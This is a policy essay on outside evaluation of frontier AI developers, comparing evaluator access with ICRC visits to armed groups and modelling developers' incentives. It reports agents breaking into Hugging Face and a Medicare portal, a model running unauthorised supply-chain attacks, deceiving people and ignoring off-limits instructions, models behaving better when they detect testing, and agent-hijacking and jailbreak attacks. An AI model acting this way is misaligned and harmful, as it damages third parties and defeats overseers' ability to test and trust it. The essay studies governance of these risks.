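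On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The statute in that case covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the majority held that training a model not to perform certain tasks is manipulation, whatever the motive. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public views. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress meant to stop saboteurs, not an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions. Still, the Pentagon's worry was understandable. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that an army cannot plan around a supplier that reserves control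 over lawful military uses of its product.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported the government's opposition on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of defence work, although the California court has permanently blocked the designation it reviewed, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

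The Pentagon was seeking fewer restrictions, not trying to examine a model or make one safer. It did not get them from Anthropic, whose reported valuation has since passed $900 billion. The dispute is evidence that a home state can threaten a developer's business, but not that it can make the developer do what it wants.

### The order against foreign users

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards for public use. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals anywhere, including those it employed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5:21 pm and did not specify the security concern. The company switched off both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

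The government had heard of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The report came from Amazon, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Before the launch, American and British officials, private groups and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a method that broadly defeated them. That testing was negotiated access on a large scale, but it did not stop the government from acting on one new report.

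In late June the department let selected organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June, after two weeks of work with the company, it lifted the controls on both models. The White House had also asked OpenAI to limit its forthcoming GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners, which OpenAI said should not become the long-term default. By mid-July, CNBC's sources were saying that officials decided which organisations could use the two companies' most restricted models, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). The White House still called participation voluntary.

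The executive order of 2 June disclaimed any power to license new models, but ten days later the government used export law to take one off the market. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded". Anthropic considered the export order a mistake but obeyed it the same day, which no rebel commander would do for the government he was fighting.

So the second premise is false for the United States. Its government can stop a developer from selling a model, which is one of the hardest functions to perform through negotiated access. But it has no law that sets out when officials should use this power and what evidence they need. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. In *Send them in*, Leicht considers executive intervention volatile and worries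 that giving security agencies too large a role would put power beyond democratic oversight.

Export law is also poorly suited to the dangers that evaluators have found inside companies. As worded, the directive would have let Anthropic's American staff keep using both models internally. A similar order to OpenAI would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face a month later, because the agents were running in OpenAI's own tests.

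Armed groups and American AI developers are in almost opposite positions. *Inviting non-state armed groups to the table* (Heffes and Somer, 2020) points out that international humanitarian law binds armed groups just as it binds states. The ICRC therefore deals with groups that have clear legal duties, but often nobody is able to enforce them. American officials could enforce a testing law against developers, but Congress has not passed one.

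### Foreign governments and private evaluators

The second premise is partly true for Britain, because its power extends only to its own market and the companies' British offices. The European Union has used its market to gain legal powers over developers, but such powers can make voluntary cooperation harder. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator.

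An outside state also needs the consent of the developer's home government. The June directive applied to AISI's British testers as well as to customers, even if Anthropic was willing to keep working with them. The ICRC has the same problem, as states hamper its work with 42% of armed groups. Those states are often the groups' enemies, whereas a developer's home government may be protecting an advantage it shares with the developer.

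Outside states can try to depend less on American models. RUSI describes British defence and technology companies planning to build a "sovereign" frontier model, and governments elsewhere turning to models anyone can download. A country with its own model would be harder to cut off. But it would not learn any more about what OpenAI's agents were doing in California, and it could still suffer a breach like the one in Australia.

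METR and other private evaluators come closest to the ICRC's position. The second premise holds for them because, according to RUSI, outsiders' access largely depends on the companies. But this reflects the evaluators' weakness rather than the developers' strength, and a legislature could remedy it. Leicht wants the American government to empower outside evaluators and secure their access to developers. No legislature can secure the ICRC's access to territory that rebels control.

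The argument therefore relies on a change of subject. It is plausible when applied to METR, which has to accept whatever access it can negotiate. But its conclusion is about how society should govern developers, and society includes the US government, which would be settling for negotiated access by choice.

### Prisoners and models

The third premise, that access yields knowledge and some restraint, is true of both armed groups and developers, but visitors look for very different things in each case. A delegate in a prison can see how many people share a cell, look at an injury or notice that a man on last month's list is missing. Prisoners know what has happened to them, and some will describe it in private.

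An armed group that beats prisoners knows that it does, so a visitor's main problem is concealment. A developer may not know about its model's dangerous properties, so it can mislead an evaluator without hiding anything. Those properties may not show up in testing, especially if the model behaves better when it detects a test.

The courts in the Anthropic cases disagreed about whether the company could technically enforce its limits on military use. Judge Lin found that the limits were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The majority in Washington believed that Anthropic could enforce them through training, so that Claude might fail to act when a defence system needed it. At the hearing in May, one of those judges called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk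 Label*.

Evaluators do have some advantages over prison visitors. They can run the same test thousands of times, change one condition and run it again, which nobody can do with a prison. They can also interview engineers, who have less to fear than prisoners and in California have legal protection if they report dangers. But interpreting what evaluators find takes specialist skill. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that publishing more information cannot replace outside audits, both for this reason and because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checking designed to withstand deception. A few weeks in a developer's offices would be near the bottom of that scale.

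### Who gets hurt, and how often

The ICRC visits detainees held by an armed group and can ask for them by name on its next visit. A developer does not know most of the people it may harm. Nobody could have listed the people at risk from OpenAI's agents before the agents broke into Hugging Face or the Australian Medicare portal.

An evaluator has no particular person to protect, which removes much of what makes a prison visit useful. One source of restraint is also weaker for developers. Thomson and Jo found that rebels who relied on local support were more likely to admit the ICRC. A developer relies on its customers, who may be happy with a model that harms other people.

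Outsiders who know that an AI developer has harmed them are in a much better position to use the law than an armed group's prisoners are. A prisoner who complains may be beaten again, but Hugging Face could investigate the break-in on its own systems and publicise it, and California could sue. This favours enforcement over access, at least for harms that the victims can detect.

The comparison also depends on the pattern of harm. The ICRC's method relies on repeat visits. If guards beat half as many prisoners by the third visit, the visits have done a great deal of good, even though some beatings continue. Abuse between visits is terrible for its victims, but delegates can still help the other prisoners.

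Many incidents with AI agents so far have done limited damage, and developers can learn from them. Evaluators and developers also worry about failures that nobody could reverse, such as losing control of a very capable model. Prison visits that prevented nine beatings out of ten would be a great success, but preventing most irreversible failures is not enough. If each of ten successive models had one disastrous flaw, and evaluators had an independent 90% chance of catching each flaw, they would have only about a 35% chance of catching all ten (0.9¹⁰). This example is deliberately harsh in assuming that every model has a disastrous flaw, and compulsory inspections could miss flaws at the same rate. But an inspector with legal powers could hold a model back when the evidence was unclear.

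Tech Policy Press makes a similar distinction between boilers, which cause isolated accidents, and general-purpose AI, which could also cause severe systemic harm. It concludes that governments and companies should set up trusted outside assessors before the first disaster. This is sensible, but trust in the assessors does not give them power to stop a release.

### Rivals

A prison visit gives an armed group's enemies little advantage, but testing alone can delay a developer's release while rivals win its customers.

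The Pentagon used this rivalry. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, none of which had raised its concerns, and OpenAI signed a contract soon after Anthropic refused. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and sought to amend it, according to Chatham House. An evaluator cannot play developers off against each other so easily, because it has much less to offer than a large customer. Competition may even reward the developer that gives evaluators the least time. The humanitarian comparison offers little guidance here, except that agencies do better when they agree on common terms in advance.

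RUSI applies the same idea to developers. Without a shared standard for access, each company negotiates alone and is easier for a government to pressure. A shared standard would give companies a better reason to refuse an improper demand, and evaluators a better answer to a company that claims its rivals allow less access.

### What the host controls

Armed groups and AI developers are most alike in ways that should make visitors cautious. Armed groups that want recognition have a reason to be seen admitting outsiders, and developers benefit when they can say that a government institute has tested a model. Both get some of the benefit as soon as the visitors arrive, whatever the visitors find. Critics of humanitarian engagement have long worried that it legitimises armed groups. An evaluator's name on a product launch raises the same concern, particularly if the public never learns how little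 time the evaluator had.

An AI developer, like an armed group, also controls what its visitors see, and it can mislead them without meaning to by deciding what is relevant. METR and Redwood's investigators misread part of the Hugging Face attack until OpenAI gave them a wider set of transcripts, though the company does not seem to have staged anything for them.

The ICRC insists on standard conditions for its visits. AI evaluators have no agreed equivalent, so a developer can give an evaluator a week with a model and call it outside testing. The ICRC's conditions would need to be adapted for AI, perhaps into a right to choose which records to search and to repeat a test on the finished model. METR could adopt such conditions now without any change in the law. It would then have to refuse some invitations, and a developer might turn to a less demanding evaluator.

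### Whether the comparison is an insult

A developer might object to being compared with armed groups that take hostages and recruit children. AI companies are lawful businesses with customers, shareholders and known addresses. They published many of the incidents their critics now cite, and Anthropic shut down its newest product within hours of receiving a government letter.

The comparison, however, is about bargaining position, not moral standing. Armed groups and AI developers both control something that others want to examine, and both can refuse access. The ICRC also negotiates prison visits with elected governments, and asks them for the same conditions. *The brave new world of 'Tech-plomacy'* (2023), in Red Cross Red Crescent Magazine, describes the ICRC's "senior techplomacy delegate", Philippe Stoll, as a kind of diplomat to technology companies and research laboratories, and nobody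 takes his job as an accusation against them. Kris observes that governments already treat large companies as rival geopolitical actors, and use rewards and threats on them as they would on other states.

The objection is still important, though, because being lawful affects a company's bargaining position as well as its reputation. A lawful company has bank accounts that a court can freeze, staff who will not break the law for it, and investors who expect it to obey orders. These make enforcement possible, and most armed groups have none of them.

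## Why developers agree to be examined, and who can end it

Developers agree to be examined because they expect something in return. No American court or regulator made OpenAI or Anthropic open its offices to METR, and both companies had reasons to refuse. Outside evaluators might leak a trade secret or find something embarrassing, and Charnock and colleagues warn that courts can order the disclosure of what evaluators write down. An American court made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, for example.

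### What developers gain

One benefit to developers is skilled security testing at public expense. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's tests of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for a user. CAISI's staff found two security flaws that they at first thought attackers couldn't use, because other parts of the design blocked them. The staff then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. In some circumstances, it would have let an attacker control the systems the agent could reach and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

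AISI offers developers something similar. It spent five months building a simulated company network with no deliberate way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, and its fastest run cost about $50. OpenAI learned this without having to build the test. Early warnings can also save a developer money. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack had temporarily slowed its model development and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

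Developers also want people to trust them. OpenAI's account of the government tests lists increased adoption of AI among the results. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has tried to get AI companies to compete on safety. He has since explained how this works in recruitment, in a passage quoted in the blogger thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. The blogger likes the method but notes that people who want a job at Anthropic may exaggerate how much the practice matters to them. OpenAI and Anthropic also want investors to trust them, since both may soon sell shares to the public.

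Developers also value good relations with government. OpenAI says it entered its agreements because frontier development must happen in close collaboration with allied governments. Companies are less likely to advertise their commercial motive. A developer that has watched the American government's two disputes with Anthropic will want officials to know its models well and think well of the company.

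The evidence that developers want to head off legislation is mixed. President Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he would let it continue, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) likewise took the White House Accord as a sign that no regulation was coming for now. Politicians who oppose a law can therefore cite voluntary scrutiny as a reason not to pass one. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies should set voluntary standards alongside legislation, because laws take time to pass, and proposes principles for such laws. A company that sincerely wants a law can also hope to influence its content.

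Developers share less with examiners they have not chosen. On 10 August 2026 the American congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic for logs and other information about its models' break-ins, and the company replied two weeks later. In a second letter, on 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had withheld the logs and not fully answered most of his questions. One of these was how often a model inside the company had acted outside its authorised environment in the past year. A single member of Congress cannot compel an answer. On 12 September, Anthropic offered evaluators permanent access.

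### The September pledges

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported on 12 September that Anthropic had offered to host embedded evaluators whether or not its rivals did. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the evaluators' tasks: checking that the company follows its own safety practices, reporting incidents, and helping to assess whether models act as intended, including during training. Altman said giving evaluators employee-like access was a good idea and OpenAI would do it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

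Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay for the work, led by Accenture's AI business, Faculty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they examine. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Faculty may do the job well, but a business partner is an awkward first choice for work meant to earn public trust. Anthropic says that standards for access, reporting and funding are not settled, and it is discussing pilots with non-profits that would pay their own costs.

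OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on 16 November. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. Transluce, which studies AI behaviour, has six weeks to assess how good OpenAI's own tests are. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

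These are serious assignments, and METR can set its own priorities within the training run. But thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* argues that they fall well short of employee-like access. They are short pilots, the evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour rather than a study of one run. None of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the first task on Amodei's list. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

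The negotiations had already caused friction inside the company. That autumn OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni later wrote that in his last week he had seen auditors haggling over small improvements in access that he believed Altman had already promised. Even if OpenAI's account is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators, and an embedded assessment depends heavily on those conversations.

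### Why silence should look bad

Economic theory gives a reason to expect voluntary scrutiny to spread without a law. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that if sellers can prove the quality of their products at no cost, and buyers know this, nearly all of them will. The best seller discloses to stand out. Buyers then expect lower quality from those that stay silent, which gives the next best seller a reason to disclose, and so on down.

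Suppose four developers have safety scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30. Each knows its own score. Customers know the four scores but not which developer has which, and they value each developer's product according to the safety they expect.

| Developers still silent | Score customers assume for each | What the best of them gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 70, 50, 30 | 60 | 30 |
| 70, 50, 30 | 50 | 20 |
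| 50, 30 | 40 | 10 |
| 30 | 30 | 0 |

By the end, only the developer that scores 30 has not disclosed its score, and it gains nothing by staying silent because customers assume the score is 30. The other developers disclosed theirs without a regulator asking.

The result depends on disclosure placing no burden on the developer. If staff time, delay and the risk of leaks add up to a burden equivalent to 15 points, the developers at 90 and 70 still do better by disclosing. The developer at 50 would be left with 35 if it disclosed, while customers assume 40 if it stays silent, so it stays silent and customers cannot tell it from the developer at 30. If customers had assumed the worst about silence from the start, the developer at 50 would have disclosed, because 35 is better than 30. A public habit of treating refusal as a bad sign can therefore make up for some of the burden of disclosure.

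Customers can also infer less from a developer's silence when it may have an innocent explanation. Suppose that half of all developers, good and bad alike, cannot get tested, perhaps because no evaluator is available, and that customers cannot tell which ones these are. The untestable developers have an average score of 60. If the testable developers at 50 and 30 also stay silent, customers will value each silent developer at about 53, so the developer at 50 would look worse by disclosing its score.

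The argument fails if customers do not care about safety, because a proven score of 90 then earns the developer nothing extra. If they care half as much as in the example, the top developer's gain of 30 points is worth only 15, which just covers the cost of disclosure. This dependence on customers is a serious problem for AI, because many of the people a model may harm are not the developer's customers. Large businesses may care more, because an agent that exceeds its limits could damage their own systems.

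Developers also cannot yet prove that a model is safe, because it may behave well only when it picks up signs of a test. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and found that their outputs mentioned possibly being tested more often than those of any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Charnock and colleagues also warn that one-off assessments take place only when the developer wants them, so it can choose a time when it expects a good result.

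The September pledges support the theory less than they first appear to. Altman followed Amodei almost at once, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support for embedded evaluators. But the theory is about proof, and promising to host evaluators is much easier than publishing what they find. Customers who hear that four developers welcome outside scrutiny still do not know which is the 90 and which is the 30.

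### How AISI lost early access, and got it back

Around the end of August 2026, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. In simulated hacking exercises, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that the target relies on. It did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Astra sometimes invented people to deceive the software's developers, and sometimes continued after being clearly told that a target was off limits. AISI had switched off OpenAI's usual safeguards and cautioned that the model might have acted differently because it suspected it was in a simulation, but a government would still want to know about this behaviour before release.

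Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only, and did not give it to AISI. American testing organisations received it, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing. British officials worried that American companies were becoming more protectionist, but the government replied publicly that AISI had tested Astra just the week before.

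Anthropic said at launch that only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that AISI did not have access to the model. AISI said Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States did.

On 22 September the two companies released more models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, met Trump in New York, on a trip he used to promote AISI as a leader in global AI safety. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed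 to Bloomberg that the request had been made. According to Reuters, the explanation given was that the US government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models.

A senior American official gave Politico a blunter reason for wanting to review models before AISI: "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, AISI may have received Astra only because American testers had already finished with it, and the fact that AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 does not show that Anthropic was less willing than OpenAI to give it access. Anthropic has not explained its decision, but its launch announcement suggests that it was waiting for the US government.

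The British government announced on 12 October that AISI would keep its early access. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, describes this as a reversal of American policy and reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change. Narayan said that AISI was already testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not give a full list, so it is unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. He was very confident about the latest generation, but also said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

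AISI has kept its access so far. It tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before their release in November, as did METR and another evaluator, Frontier Design. It also tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without the public version's guardrails against cyberattacks.

### Consent and permission

To test an American model early, AISI needs both the developer's consent and the US government's permission, much as the ICRC often needs both an armed group's consent and the state's permission. CAISI needs only the developer's consent because it is part of the US government. METR usually needs only consent too, but an order like the one in June would shut out any foreigners on its staff.

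OpenAI and Anthropic could apparently have refused the September request without breaking the law, because it was not an order like the one in June. But after what had happened in June, refusing would have been risky. A voluntary arrangement with one government can also end because the developer has made a different voluntary agreement with another.

Britain had to solve the problem in Washington. Offering Anthropic better security or a quicker test would not have helped if the company was waiting for permission. A British law making testing a condition of sale would probably not have helped either, because Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 to anyone in Britain.

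The American policy also weakened the pressure on developers to disclose. Without the policy, people could have asked what Anthropic was hiding when AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1. Once the White House's request was public, there was an innocent explanation for why AISI did not have the model. Any developer whose model AISI has not tested can now hint at the same explanation.

### Developers outside the arrangements

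Some large American developers take part in some kinds of scrutiny and avoid others. Meta has no agreement with CAISI, but it gave METR non-public information for the *Frontier Risk Report* and let METR publish without seeking its approval. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company that hosts a voluntary assessment can end up worse off than one that doesn't. The host risks bad publicity and lawsuits over what evaluators find, while a company that stays out may have the same problems and never face questions about them. This could discourage other developers from agreeing to assessments, or lead them to offer evaluators less.

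None of CAISI's five agreements is with a Chinese developer. Most of the motives that work on American companies are weak for Chinese ones. A Chinese company has little hope of winning favour in Washington, and giving an American agency an unreleased model could get it into trouble in Beijing. Politics is another obstacle. Amodei proposed that Western governments eventually try to coordinate with China on the pace of AI development, but he also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

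Since 2023, however, China has required companies to undergo a security assessment and register before offering the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion. The Chinese government therefore has a power to compel examination that the American government lacks. Officials have used it largely to check for forbidden political content, and those checks reveal little about whether a model can hack into a foreign hospital.

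Evaluators can examine many Chinese models without their developers' agreement, because the developers publish the weights. In September 2025 CAISI released a study of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which DeepSeek could not have ended because CAISI ran the models on its own servers. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. With a common jailbreak, the same model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

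In some ways, downloading a model gives evaluators better access than any developer has granted them. They have full white-box access for as long as they like, because neither the developer nor its home state can withdraw the copy. Other groups can repeat their work on an identical copy. An evaluator studying deception would not need OpenAI's help to run the kind of experiment that Apollo and OpenAI ran on o3.

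The weights do not include the training data, the company's own test results or records of how it uses its models internally, so a copy of the model would not be enough to explain an incident like the one at Hugging Face. If the company offers the model through its own website, it may have added filters or changed the model there, so the downloaded version can behave differently.

Testing before publication still requires the developer's consent, and it matters more for open-weight models. If an evaluator finds a dangerous ability only after publication, the developer can fix its next model and warn people about the current one, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using them. OpenAI did some of this testing itself before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained a version to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, to see what a malicious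 user might achieve, and had outside experts review its methods.

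## Whether findings change what developers do

An evaluator can show that a safeguard fails, but only the developer can repair it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both repaired flaws that outsiders found. How strongly these repairs support negotiated access depends on what the companies would have done without outside evaluators, and on whether anyone has yet asked them for a very expensive repair. Scholars of international relations argued over the same two points in the 1990s, when they tried to explain why states comply with treaties that nobody enforces.

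### Why parties keep agreements

In *On Compliance* (1993), the American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes began by observing that states keep most of their treaty promises most of the time, although other states seldom punish a breach. They thought this was unsurprising because governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and officials then tend to follow the rules by default, since reconsidering every decision takes time and effort.

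Chayes and Chayes blamed few treaty breaches on deliberate cheating and more on ambiguous text, states' lack of money or skill to comply, or deadlines too short for the changes required. Punishment does little about these last three causes. They recommended clearer rules, open reporting, technical help and persistent discussion in which states have to explain their conduct. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, works partly this way. It gives poorer countries later deadlines and has a fund to help them switch.

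George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that compliance was high and punishment rare, but suspected that states mostly signed treaties that required little of them. Almost every driver would obey a speed limit of 200 kilometres an hour, even with hardly any police. They defined a treaty's depth as how much it changes what a state would otherwise have done. States gain more by breaking a deeper treaty, so the penalty has to be larger. A good record with shallow treaties is therefore no evidence that help and dialogue could sustain deep ones.

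For AI developers, the two theories differ mainly on expensive repairs. If Chayes and Chayes are right, a company that receives a clear report will usually act on it, and delays will come from overstretched staff or vague requests. If Downs and his colleagues are right, the company will promptly fix flaws that are cheap to repair but leave the expensive ones unless someone can penalise the company. Anthropic's one-day repair of a monitoring gap fits both theories. The deeds of commitment signed by armed groups give some support to Chayes and Chayes, since they seem to have reduced the use of a valuable weapon without any real penalty, though the evidence is fragile.

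### A developer's choice in figures

A small model with illustrative figures, in arbitrary units, shows how these incentives work. Nobody has measured the real figures. Suppose a developer must decide whether to skip a safeguard, such as monitoring every internal test, and whether to admit evaluators.

- Skipping the safeguard gains the developer *g* = 100 in time and computing power.
- Hosting evaluators is worth *b* = 30 in free testing and public trust.
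- If the developer skips the safeguard and hosts evaluators, they detect the breach with chance *d*, and exposure costs the company *r* = 80.
- Refusing access costs *s* = 20, because people become suspicious.

A developer that keeps the safeguard and admits evaluators gets *b*, which is 30. If it skips the safeguard and admits them, it gets *g* + *b* − *dr* on average. If it skips the safeguard and refuses access, it gets *g* − *s*, which is 80. If it keeps the safeguard and refuses access, it loses 20.

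When evaluators catch half of all breaches, the developer does best by skipping the safeguard and still giving the evaluators access, for a payoff of 90, because it benefits from looking open and may not be caught. If the evaluators improve and catch 90% of breaches, the same choice yields only 58, so the developer denies them access and still skips the safeguard, for a payoff of 80.

The developer starts to refuse when *dr* exceeds *b* + *s*, which here means a detection rate above 62.5%. Even perfect evaluators could not make this developer comply, because it would still get 50 if exposure were certain, compared with 30 for keeping the safeguard.

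Legal powers change the result, but only in combination. In the table, the fine applies whenever evaluators detect a skipped safeguard.

| Arrangement | Keep safeguard, admit | Skip safeguard, admit | Skip safeguard, refuse | Developer's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, *d* = 0.5 | 30 | 90 | 80 | Skip and admit |
| Voluntary, *d* = 0.9 | 30 | 58 | 80 | Skip and refuse |
| Compelled entry only, *d* = 0.9 | 30 | 58 | Not available | Skip and admit |
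| Fine of 120 only, *d* = 0.9 | 30 | −50 | 80 | Skip and refuse |
| Compelled entry and fine, *d* = 0.9 | 30 | −50 | Not available | Keep and admit |

Compelled entry alone stops the developer from hiding, but exposure still costs it less than the safeguard would. A fine alone also fails, because the developer can avoid it by keeping evaluators out. When it faces both, the developer complies. The fine could then be much smaller than 120. If evaluators catch 90% of breaches, anything above about 31 is enough, but if they catch 50%, the fine has to exceed 120. Skilled evaluators are therefore valuable to a regulator even when the law guarantees them entry.

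Voluntary access is enough when the developer does better by complying than by either alternative. Complying is better than skipping the safeguard and granting access if *dr* is greater than *g*, and better than skipping the safeguard and refusing access if *b* + *s* is greater than *g*. The example fails both conditions. If the developer gained only 40 by skipping the safeguard, both conditions would hold at a detection rate of 90%, because *dr* would be 72 and *b* + *s* would be 50. Voluntary access works well for safeguards that developers gain little by skipping, as Downs and his colleagues would predict, and anyone who looked only at those safeguards would conclude that developers keep their word.

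A developer's managers may also value safety for its own sake. If keeping the safeguard were worth 60 to them, regardless of what evaluators did, their net gain from skipping it would fall from 100 to 40, and they would comply without a law. Some people at AI companies plainly care about safety, but outsiders cannot observe how much, or whether that concern will survive a change of management or a rival's product launch.

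The example also leaves out honest mistakes. Suppose a developer always keeps its safeguards, but there is a 30% chance that they contain a serious flaw it doesn't know about. With voluntary access and no fine, it still gains on average by admitting evaluators who catch 90% of flaws (30 − 0.9 × 0.3 × 80 = 8.4). If it is fined 120 for every flaw they find, it loses 24 on average by admitting them, slightly more than the 20 it loses by refusing. A fine that treats mistakes and deliberate breaches alike could therefore lead honest companies to refuse access too, unless access is mandatory. Chayes and Chayes would regard this as a good reason to help the company before punishing it.

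In practice, access is also rarely all or nothing. A developer facing excellent evaluators could admit them but limit what they may examine, reducing their chance of detecting the breach from 90% to 50%. This would be worth 90 to the developer, which is more than it would get from refusing openly, and it would avoid the bad publicity. Even if many companies welcome evaluators, they may be limiting access in this way.

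Competition makes the problem worse by raising *g*, because the time a company saves on a safeguard may decide who leads the market. Safety findings may be unable to offset this. Gan models a scenario in which every developer starts by spending 5% of its computing power on safety. If they all raise this to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%, whereas a common rule on research reduces it to 4.1%. The percentages depend on the assumed scenario, but the gap arises because higher safety spending does not change the race itself.

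### Scoring the companies' promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that signed the White House pledges between July 2023 and July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had arranged for outsiders to attack its models to find flaws, or had a programme to detect insider threats. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024, with some help from an AI search tool, and awarded a point for an indicator only if they found enough evidence that the company had done what it promised.

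The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body concerned with AI safety, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Companies scored worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

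These scores measure published evidence, not conduct. Under seven of the eight commitments, the companies had not promised to publish anything, and a company may have good security reasons for not describing how it protects its weights. Some of the companies that scored zero on weight security develop few models of their own. A company could also earn a point with a convincing document that nobody outside had checked. Both the low average and OpenAI's high score are therefore weaker evidence than they seem of whether companies kept their promises.

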